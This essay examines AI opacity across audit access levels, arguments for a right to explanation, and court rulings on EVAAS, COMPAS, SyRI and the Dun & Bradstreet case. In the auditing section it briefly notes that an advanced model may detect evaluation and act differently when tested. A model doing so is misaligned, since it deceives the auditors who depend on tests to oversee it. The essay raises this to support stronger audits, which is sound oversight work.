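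### Finding the cause

A regulator who knows that a system treats a group badly may also want to know why. The training data may be skewed, some factor may be standing in for birthplace, or the program may misread forms with foreign addresses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access and argues that auditors who can only submit inputs and see outputs will miss a lot.

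| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs she chooses | She can test for known problems and search for new ones by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability a model gives each possible next word | She can direct her search better |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the system, but not to copy its weights | She can use nearly all white-box methods with less risk of a leak |
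| White-box | Full access to the weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain the system | She can trace failures to parts of the system and look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results | She can trace problems to the data or to people's decisions, and design better tests |

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access rather than a higher level of it. An auditor might have all of a network's weights and none of the documents, or the reverse.

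The number of possible inputs limits what an auditor can learn from queries. Suppose an application form consists of 40 yes-or-no questions. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to fill it in, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take 35 years, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. With white-box access, she can calculate gradients, which show how the output would change if each input changed slightly, and use them to look for failures much more efficiently.

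Queries also don't show which part of a system is responsible for an output. A company may have put a filter in front of its model, and an auditor who sees only the final output can't test the two separately. An explanation from the company can also mislead her, so she needs a way to check it against the system.

Google argued to the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as studying its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, because auditors can learn little from a neural network's code about what the network has learned. But that limitation is not a reason to deny them the weights, the training data or the results of internal tests. Researchers who examined some widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked.

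Even if a bank gives a regulator full access to its network, the network's complexity can still keep the regulator from checking it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting networks are imperfect, and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large ones thoroughly.

A regulator may not have to find the cause herself. She could order the bank to fix the problem and then test the system again. But the bank might train the system to give the right answers on the cases she complained about without fixing the underlying fault. She can guard against this by testing the system on cases the bank hasn't seen. This should work reasonably well for a credit model with 20 inputs, but less well for a language model that accepts any text.

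### Assigning fault

To decide who is at fault, an examiner needs to know what people did and what they knew at the time. A neural network's inputs, outputs and weights don't show this. In the UnitedHealth case, journalists found that managers had set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predictions from a system called nH Predict. Someone could have understood the system perfectly without learning about this target. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the company to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and information about its internal AI review board. Cofone points out that the court did not ask it to publish source code.

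Amazon tried to automate hiring with a system trained on its past hiring data, and the system put women at a disadvantage. Cofone and Strandburg say that automation moved human discretion from the recruiters to the people who designed the system. To assign blame, one would want to know who chose the data, whether anyone raised the risk of bias, and what the company did when it found out.

Kroll rejects the excuse, which developers might offer, that nobody could have foreseen what such a complex system would do. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but we still punish them if they fall below an accepted standard of care. The comparison is a good one, but medicine has had a long time to develop its standards, and Kroll concedes that the question of what counts as responsible behaviour in software is "almost entirely unexplored". An examiner could therefore have every email and test report,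 and a better understanding of neural networks, and still not know whether the developers did enough.

### Predicting what a system will do next

Regulators also want to know whether a system will stay safe when circumstances change. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the system. This problem arises for a bank's model when a recession changes who applies for loans, and it is much greater for general-purpose models, which people use for purposes nobody has tested.

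Casper and colleagues think that looking inside a model can provide stronger evidence than queries can. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a language model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. She can only collect examples by querying the model, but white-box access lets her check whether its internal activity differs according to the user's politics. If she found no difference, she would have good reason to think the model doesn't pander. But a model that understands what people write will probably register that a user has called herself a conservative whether or not it panders to her, so the test would seldom give a clear answer.

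Retraining is probably more useful. Developers often train models not to use harmful abilities, but a little further training can bring those abilities back. An auditor who can retrain a model can find out what someone else might do with it if it leaked, which she can't learn by questioning the model as it is.

Some authorities now have the legal power to investigate such models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). By contrast, Rost explains that in early 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and companies that refused didn't have to tell Parliament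 or the public. The EU is less strict about high-risk systems such as those used in credit scoring, where it relies heavily on providers to assess themselves.

The Commission's powers can help it overcome secrecy, but they don't make a model's behaviour easier to predict. They also don't remove what Rost calls adversarial opacity. An advanced model may detect that it is being evaluated and adjust its behaviour, so good behaviour in a test may not show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. This weakens one of the main advantages of querying a system, that auditors see how it really behaves. A credit model that outputs a single number doesn't have this problem, though its developers could still adjust it to do well on tests they know about.

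### Which obstacles come from opacity

Secrecy, complexity and other obstacles affect the examiner's tasks differently.

| Task | Whether inputs and outputs are enough | Secrecy | Complexity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding harm | Usually, if they include data on outcomes and groups | A serious obstacle | A minor one | Missing data, weak enforcement |
| Finding the cause | Sometimes | A serious obstacle | A serious obstacle for large networks | Poor records |
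| Assigning fault | No | A serious obstacle | A minor one | Unclear standards of care |
| Predicting behaviour | Only in conditions similar to the tests | An obstacle, because it rules out stronger tests | The main obstacle | Unforeseeable changes in the world |

The table may explain why Zednik says in one place that examiners ask why-questions and in another that they ask how-questions. An examiner looking for discrimination mainly needs to know which facts about people affect their scores. An examiner who has to predict how a model will behave in new conditions would benefit from knowing how it works inside.

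Performance-based audits, which Zerilli and colleagues favour, are especially well suited to finding harm. But they depend on records that companies often prefer to keep private, and a company can hinder a regulator simply by not disclosing that it uses a system. Disclosure helps less with predicting how a system will behave, since even the developers of a large general-purpose model can't rule out a hidden failure.

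## Whether opacity wrongs the people who are decided about

If opacity matters only when it stops people such as regulators from doing their jobs, it can't matter to a loan applicant, who has no such job.

But she may still need to correct a mistake in her file, contest a refusal, or plan so that her next application succeeds. Someone whose old loan records trained the system may want to decide whether the bank should have those records. Opacity can hinder all of these things, but hindering someone does not always wrong them. A secret formula also hinders a fraudster, who has no claim to see it. Opacity wrongs the applicant only if the bank owes her the chance to do these things, or owes her the knowledge itself.

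These activities don't all require the same knowledge. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, discuss a distinction between recourse and appeal. Someone who seeks recourse assumes the decision was correct and asks what she could change about herself, while someone who appeals thinks the decision may be wrong. One letter can sometimes serve both purposes. If the bank writes that an income of £30,030 would have been enough, an applicant who earns £25,000 learns what to aim for, and one who earns £35,000 learns that the bank has her income wrong.

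People also need more than an explanation to contest a decision. Lyons and colleagues mention American state agencies that did not tell people about a decision, explained it inadequately, or did not say how to appeal. Only the inadequate explanations kept people from knowing why the system decided as it did. The other two failures would have made decisions hard to contest even if the system had been simple.

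### Self-advocacy

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to introduce an argument based on "informed self-advocacy", which combines three abilities. People need to represent their interests to those who make the rules, adjust their behaviour to the rules in order to reach their goals, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. In steps, the argument is:

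1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they can't realistically avoid an institution's power.
2. Opacity threatens that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People have a right to a protection that meets these conditions.
6. Therefore they have a right to explanation.

The fifth step comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who understands rights as limits on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. A burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it. The first step excludes trivial cases such as film recommendations but can include private banks in societies where people need credit to carry out their plans.

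One might doubt the third step, because evidence that something has gone wrong could be enough. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint without ever getting an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that her credit score cost her a job is unlikely to know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

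This reply shows that a bare score is not enough for most people, but it also suggests that they need lawyers. Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates, like the caseworkers in welfare offices, who could collect similar complaints and notice a pattern. With their help, an applicant might not need an explanation until the pattern gave grounds for suspicion. Vredenburgh accepts this for discrimination in hiring.

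The explanations are of two kinds. A normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. A causal explanation tells people what they can do to satisfy the rule, based on what generally causes people to repay loans, not on what caused a particular refusal. Some of what Vredenburgh thinks the bank owes its applicants is therefore general knowledge about borrowing, which they could get from a good book on household finance. They would still need the bank's rule to know which good financial habits count in its decisions.

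The fourth step faces a dilemma because general explanations are easy to provide but may be useless, while detailed personal ones may be too burdensome. Vredenburgh thinks high-level rules are often enough, and gives the example of an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The system would treat her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, and demand that she repay benefits she was entitled to when she had no work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their own cases.

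The example is favourable because the rule is a single line of arithmetic. A simple rule offered as a description of a network with a million weights may mislead people into thinking they understand the network. For systems like this, Vredenburgh makes the requirement depend on what is at stake. If a system distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, using it violates the right if people have no opportunity to learn how to conform to its rules. If it distributes benefits, vaguer explanations may be enough, because competitors only need to be equally well placed. But competitors who know nothing are also equally well placed, so people's interest in planning must also set a minimum for how much is explained.

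### Planning a life around unknown criteria

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, bases the case against opacity entirely on how it affects people's ability to plan. Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for every government job. It is fair, and it chooses better than any team of people or rival program. The government is accountable for GOV-1's mistakes, and rejected applicants can have another system consider their case. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for high grades or go abroad on an exchange, or whether she was wrong to give up her role in the student union for an extra maths course.

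Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. Someone who doesn't know what causes an outcome doesn't know how to influence it. If the outcome could change her life, this ignorance makes her less able to shape her life according to her own goals. That ability is a form of autonomy, and autonomy matters morally, so opacity can do moral damage even when a system has no other fault.

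Under this definition, people can't knowingly influence a system that is fully opaque to them. Vaassen argues in later steps that this matters, rather than building it into the definition.

A human committee with secret criteria would put the student in the same position as GOV-1 does, so Vaassen is not holding machines to a double standard. The student would benefit from knowing reliable patterns in the decisions, such as that hardly anyone without a degree gets a job, and she doesn't need to know GOV-1's internal workings. Testers can discover these patterns by varying the answers on the questionnaire. But she may need more than the reasons a decision-maker would sincerely give. A committee may mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names without realising it, and a candidate with such a name would want to know.

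An explanation helps with planning only if it comes early. Even a clear rejection letter reaches the student years after she chose her courses. The criteria also have to stay the same, because if the government retrains GOV-1 every year, what she learned about it at 18 may be out of date when she applies at 22. The argument therefore supports publishing stable criteria in advance more than it supports explaining individual decisions.

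Publishing the criteria has drawbacks, as Vaassen accepts. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive private universities, disclosing this helps those who can afford the fees. Students may also game the criteria, for instance by joining a debating club just because GOV-1 favours members.

It is also unclear how much knowledge autonomy requires. Most people plan their careers with only a rough idea of how employers will choose, and this doesn't normally take away their autonomy. If 10,000 students compete for 100 jobs, 9,900 will fail even if they all know the criteria. But knowing the criteria would help each student decide whether to try, and what to give up for it. GOV-1 is an extreme case because it controls every government job. If ten employers each used a different system, one opaque system would matter much less.

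*Algorithms & Autonomy* argues that respecting people's autonomy includes giving them certain information, whether or not they suffer material consequences such as losing a job. If so, a student might have a complaint about secret criteria even if knowing them would not have changed her plans.

### Proper consideration and public acceptance

An applicant might also complain about how the bank handled her application. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern evidence, including whether the decision-maker ignores evidence it has or uses evidence it would be morally wrong to use. Others are practical and concern how it decides what to do. According to the paper, using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, and this counts heavily against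 opaque ones.

Suppose an applicant missed three payments while she was in hospital and encloses a letter from her doctor, but the bank's system can't read letters. The bank has ignored relevant evidence, which may wrong her even if she never finds out. What the bank knows therefore matters as well as what she knows, because the bank can't tell whether it considered her case properly unless it knows what its system did with the evidence.

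But transparent rules can fail in the same way. A bank that applies a published income threshold considers one number and ignores the rest of the file, including the doctor's letter. An opaque system that could read the letter might come closer to giving the applicant what the bank owes her.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls opacity a "legitimacy defect", even when the decisions are correct. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that people subject to a power widely believe its holders use it rightfully. People base this belief partly on reasons they can understand. If a system gives them none, its correct decisions look as arbitrary as its mistakes, and people have less reason to accept its authority. Abiri doesn't insist that companies explain every output. They could instead publish principles stating what their systems will and won't do, send short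 letters with reasons for serious decisions, and offer a reliable way to have decisions reviewed.

This argument is about what people believe, so it doesn't show by itself that opacity wrongs anyone. A bank could win acceptance by sending applicants friendly letters full of false reasons, and this would wrong them more than silence would. The argument also needs the premise that people are entitled to judge the power others have over them. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* contains a demand of this kind: an accountable decision-maker has to give decision-subjects a justification, and may face a sanction if they find it inadequate.

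People also want explanations more in some fields than in others. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries, whose members considered more accurate systems fairer than more explainable ones in health care and recruitment, but preferred explainable ones in criminal justice. For kidney transplants, they were comfortable with less explainable decisions as long as a doctor passed them on to patients and answered their questions. The result for recruitment is a little awkward for Vaassen, whose main example is about jobs. But GOV-1 is fair, and the jurors were judging fairness rather than trying to choose their courses as students.

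### Whether a good decision is enough

Some philosophers deny that people have a general moral right to explanation. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg argue that such a right is usually superfluous, impossible to secure, or not the best way to get what its supporters want. Their argument covers explanations of single decisions and higher-level explanations of whole systems. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Taylor similarly thinks that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging systems by their outcomes.

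On a natural version of this position, people are owed accurate and fair decisions and a working appeal. An explanation is then at most a means to these things, and the bank may choose a better means if there is one.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right to one. How rare they are depends partly on whether people can use an appeal without an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them because of errors in their files. An appeal always corrects an error. Winning is worth £500 to an applicant, and appealing costs £40 in time and paperwork. Without an explanation, each applicant knows only that the chance of success is 5%, so an appeal is worth £25 on average, which is less than it costs, and nobody appeals. If the bank tells the applicants which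 facts it relied on, the 50 can see the errors, and each gains £460 by appealing.

The appeals procedure is equally good in both cases, but in one of them nobody uses it. This also hurts other applicants, because complaints reveal faults in a system. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* compares complaints to fire alarms.

The bank could instead recheck every refusal itself. If this costs the bank little, it may be better than sending explanations, since it also protects people who wouldn't understand them. But a reviewer may not notice that a debt in the file belongs to someone else with the same name, while the applicant would notice at once if the bank told her about the debt.

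Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people are owed a justification, not an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a contagious disease and knows the blood service will test him for it. This explains why he donated but doesn't justify it, because he put other people at risk when he could have gone to his doctor.

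They think a patient near the bottom of a queue for kidneys should be given normative reasons, such as how urgently the patients need a transplant and how likely it is to succeed. Approximations of the system's calculations, like those LIME produces, don't provide these reasons. Understanding a system also doesn't make it acceptable. If a perfectly transparent system gave patients with red sports cars a lower chance of a kidney, understanding it would make people trust it less.

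This position is closer to Vredenburgh's than it first seems. What Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation also consists largely of reasons that support a decision, and Vredenburgh doesn't think that holding decision-makers to account usually requires knowing what motivated them. It is still unclear whether anyone can justify a decision without knowing how the system made it. This may be possible for kidney allocation, since doctors can compare the queue with the patients' needs and prospects. It is harder for loans, because the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

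A bank may also have a good justification for a decision that its system made for a bad reason. For example, a low income counts in favour of refusing a loan to an applicant born abroad, even if the bank would have lent to someone with the same income who was born in the country. Babic and colleagues would look at how the decisions affect different groups, which could reveal the discrimination.

None of this helps the student who faces GOV-1, since Vaassen's example already assumes that the system is accurate and fair and that she can appeal. Those who think these safeguards are enough must either say that the government doesn't owe her a chance to plan or agree that it should publish its broad criteria. Publishing them seems reasonable for most jobs, and agreeing to it would concede the part of a right to explanation that matters most to her.

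### People whose data trained the system

An earlier borrower whose records helped train the bank's system may have no decision to contest, but she may want a say in how the bank uses her data. Informed consent requires knowing at least the main implications of that use, and on Müller's account of deep opacity nobody can know these in advance, so she can't give it. The bank also can't guarantee her anonymity, because even with her name removed, one rare detail, such as an unusual nationality, may identify her and link her to the rest of the record.

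An explanation from the bank would not solve this problem, because the bank doesn't have the missing knowledge. But Müller's standard may be too strict. People often accept risks whose details nobody can foresee, and a borrower could agree to let the bank keep her records, knowing that someone might one day learn unexpected things from them. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, object that pessimists treat consent as a single, complete transaction. If consent is ongoing, the bank could come back to her, explain a new use and let her object. This works while the bank controls the data, but not after it has published them.

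It is also unclear who wrongs the borrower if nobody could have foreseen what her data would reveal. Müller says people can't be responsible for what they cannot know. However, the bank does know that it can't predict every use of her data. If it promises her anonymity anyway, it wrongs her by giving an assurance it has no basis for, which it could easily avoid doing.

Müller recommends collecting less identifiable data in the first place. Suppose a bank wants to know how many of its borrowers have hidden a debt. Each borrower tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and picks "yes" or "no" at random if it lands tails. If q is the share who have hidden a debt, the expected share of "yes" answers is

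q/2 + 1/4

so if 40% say "yes", the bank can estimate that q is 30%. But a particular borrower who says "yes" has only a 56% chance of having hidden a debt. The bank learns about its borrowers as a group without learning much about any one of them.

This method protects the people who supply the data, but not the people the bank later judges. If the bank learns that people in certain jobs often hide debts, it can refuse a new applicant who has one of those jobs, and her complaint would be about that decision rather than her consent.

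### Two refusals

Suppose the bank's network refuses a loan to Ana, who would have defaulted on it. The system is fair, and a second review confirms the refusal, but nobody can say what led to it or what would have changed it. Ben applies to another bank, which publishes its only rule, a minimum income of £30,000. He earns £35,000, but a clerk typed £25,000. The refusal letter states the rule and the figure, so Ben knows what went wrong, but the bank doesn't hear appeals.

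| View | Does it condemn Ana's refusal? | Does it condemn Ben's refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | Yes, if credit is an entitlement; less clearly if it is a benefit | Yes, because he can't hold the bank to account |
| Autonomy (Vaassen) | Yes, if the loan could change her life | No, because he knows what affects the outcome |
| Consideration (Grant and colleagues) | Only if the bank mishandled her evidence | Probably, if the bank won't look at his payslip |
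| Legitimacy (Abiri) | Yes, unless published principles and the second review are enough for people to accept it | Yes, because there is no second look |
| Justifiability (Babic and colleagues) | No, if the bank can justify it | Yes, because he meets the bank's own standard |
| Accuracy, fairness and appeal | No | Yes |

Refusing Ben was wrong on almost every view, for reasons that need not involve opacity. Vaassen's argument doesn't apply, because it concerns hidden criteria, but anyone who cares about autonomy should still object that Ben did what the rule required and it made no difference.

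Ana's case is more difficult. The refusal may even have benefited her, since she would have defaulted. Her complaint is mainly that she doesn't know whether to save more, pay off her credit card or give up on buying a house. If the bank tested altered versions of her application and told her which changes would help, that would address most of her complaint, even if the network remained just as hard to understand. She would also benefit from learning that no realistic change would help, because she could stop applying.

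Ana also can't know that the refusal was correct, because a mistaken one would look the same to her. The bank can't limit its explanations to people it has wrongly refused, because it doesn't know who they are. If explanations are needed to find mistakes, the bank also has to offer them to people it has correctly refused, like Ana.

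## What courts and laws have held about people who cannot see how they were judged

Several people who could not find out how an automated system had judged them have gone to court. Their cases are good tests of whether opacity hinders outsiders, because a judge has to say what a real person was unable to do, whereas Zednik's bank and Vaassen's GOV-1 are invented examples. A ruling doesn't prove the philosophical claim, since judges apply the law of a particular place. For example, the constitutional rule that helped schoolteachers in Texas would not help someone whose loan application a private bank had refused.

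### A score that neither teachers nor their employer could check

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district judged teachers partly by a score called EVAAS, which the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Dividing the score by its standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, gave an index:

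index = score / standard error

Each teacher's score was divided by its standard error to give an index, and teachers with an index below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. With a standard error of 2, a teacher who scored −4.02 had an index of −2.01 and received the lowest rating, while a teacher who scored −3.98 had an index of −1.99 and received the next rating up. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between two such teachers. But the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it removed a quarter of them in the 2013–14 school year.

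SAS treated its software as a trade secret and showed it to neither the teachers nor the district. The district didn't check the scores. It admitted that mistakes could happen and that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. A teacher who found a mistake would not get it corrected promptly, because the district would have to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might change everyone else's scores.

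The teachers' union and nine teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids a state to take property without due process. A teacher's contract can count as property. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal must learn the reason in enough detail to show any error. The court also relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and a general description of the laboratory's methods did not make up for that. The Houston court thought a general description of EVAAS was not enough either.

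The teachers won this point but lost the others. They argued that the scores measured good teaching poorly, and Education Week (2017) reports that the method put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores. The court replied that a government may use a blunt tool as long as it is not irrational. The teachers also argued that EVAAS was too vague for them to know how to improve their ratings. The court disagreed because the teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score and had general information about how the system worked.

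The court therefore found that secrecy made it harder for the teachers to contest their scores, but not to know what standard they had to meet. On the second point, the court required much less than the philosophers who defend people's interest in planning would. A teacher who knows that her pupils must beat the average still doesn't know what to change in her lessons.

The district settled in October 2017, before the case went to trial. By then, the court had only refused to dismiss the due process claim. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees.

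The teachers could not have checked their scores from the code alone, because each score also depended on the test results of other teachers' pupils. An independent auditor, bound to keep those results confidential, could probably have checked the scores better than a teacher could.

### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report from COMPAS, the commercial risk-scoring system, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

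In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check a COMPAS score whose calculation was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that he had this right but held that the use of COMPAS had not violated it. Loomis had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including how many times he had been arrested. He could correct wrong answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. He had also seen the same report as the sentencing judge.

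Loomis could have noticed if a clerk had typed 12 arrests instead of 2. But he couldn't find out what difference a smaller number would have made, or whether the software had miscalculated his scores, the kind of error that worried the Houston court. The judge knew no more than Loomis did, which is little comfort because it means neither of them could have found such an error. In Houston, the employer's ignorance had helped the teachers' case.

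Secrecy also affected the argument about gender. Loomis thought COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court didn't settle who was right. It held that taking gender into account makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown the sentencing judge relied on gender. He might have found this easier to show if he had known how much his gender affected his scores.

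The court restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Reports must also carry written warnings, including that the developer keeps the weights secret and that some studies suggest COMPAS may wrongly label too many minority offenders as high-risk. The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. The warning about minority offenders might help, because it suggests that their scores may be too high, but a judge cannot tell from the warning about secrecy whether a particular score is too high or too low.

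The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that the other evidence could support it. The case therefore does not clearly show whether opacity harmed Loomis. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision was unanimous. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

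### A model that the judges could not see

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked records from different public bodies, which could include data on a person's work, debts, housing, education and pension. As The Hague District Court (2020) describes it, the system gave people points for suspicious circumstances, with more points for less probable ones. A bank balance that had grown enormously in a year, for example, could suggest fraud. If someone's points reached a threshold, officials took a closer look. They might then file a risk report, which could stay on record for two years, and they didn't have to tell the person about it.

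Several civil society organisations challenged the law behind SyRI. They said the system used deep learning, while the government called it a simple decision tree. The court couldn't verify the government's description because the government refused to disclose the model, fearing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted for the sake of the case that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would allow it.

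The court held that the law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It agreed that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link people's records, but the law was not transparent or verifiable enough for it to conclude that the intrusion was proportionate. The judges found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report produced this way. People without a risk report also couldn't tell whether the government had processed their data properly. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they considered problem neighbourhoods. The court saw a risk that SyRI would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, and it couldn't tell whether the government had dealt with that risk.

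The court based its decision partly on secrecy, but it also objected to the huge range of data that officials could use and to the lack of an independent review before each project. It suggested that other safeguards might have compensated for the secrecy. It refused to order the government to disclose the model, saying that the organisations could ask for it in a different kind of court.

In this case, the judges themselves couldn't get the knowledge they needed to examine the system, even though it may have been simple enough to draw on a sheet of paper. The Dutch court counted this ignorance against the government, which had to justify the intrusion, whereas in Wisconsin Loomis had to show that something had gone wrong. How much opacity harms a person in court therefore depends partly on who has to prove what.

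### Whether European law contains a right to explanation

The Hague court left open whether SyRI made automated decisions in the sense of the GDPR. Article 22 of that law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

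Neither article mentions a right to have a particular decision explained. Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, does mention one, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create rights by themselves. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether a company had to explain its decision about a particular person or only describe in general how its system worked. *If transparency is the solution* (Smith, 2025) cites a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi as part of this debate.

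It was also unclear who had made the decision when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. The scoring company could say it had only supplied a number, and the lender could say it knew only the number. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

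The Court of Justice of the European Union turned to the right to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself properly, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought the company had done enough.

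CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included the data the company had used, the formula and the value it had given her for each factor. To let her check all this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated in the same way in the six months before and after hers.

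The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form she can understand. It can't do this just by sending her a formula or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

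Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if giving it to them would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide the outcome of such cases in advance. A company that claims to have a trade secret must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

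The ruling supports a point from each side of the philosophical exchange. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a formula is usually the wrong thing to give a customer, and the counterfactual explanation the court suggests is one of the styles they prefer. Zednik is also right that different people need different knowledge, since an authority may see details withheld from the customer.

The ruling would also improve the letter to the applicant born abroad whose risk score was 0.794. The bank could still tell her that an income of £30,030 would have been enough, but she must also be able to understand which of her personal data it used. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union, she must be able to understand how the bank used them too. The bank would therefore have to mention her birthplace, and she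 could ask whether her neighbour needed a lower income. The ruling would not help her in this way if the bank used her lack of an early credit record instead of her birthplace.

The word "actually" may make the standard hard to meet for complex systems, because a plausible story about a network's decision isn't enough if the network worked in some other way. The court didn't say what a company should do if its own engineers can't explain a result. The company could try altered versions of the application and report what changed the outcome. If that revealed nothing a customer could understand, the natural reading is that the company shouldn't use the system for such decisions.

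Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling in her favour, and then left the court in Vienna to apply the law to her case.

### What an applicant can rely on in December 2026

The GDPR rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer reads the file, considers the score and sometimes overrules it, the bank can argue that the rules don't apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to help applicants in this position. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the role the system played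 and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already give her this right.

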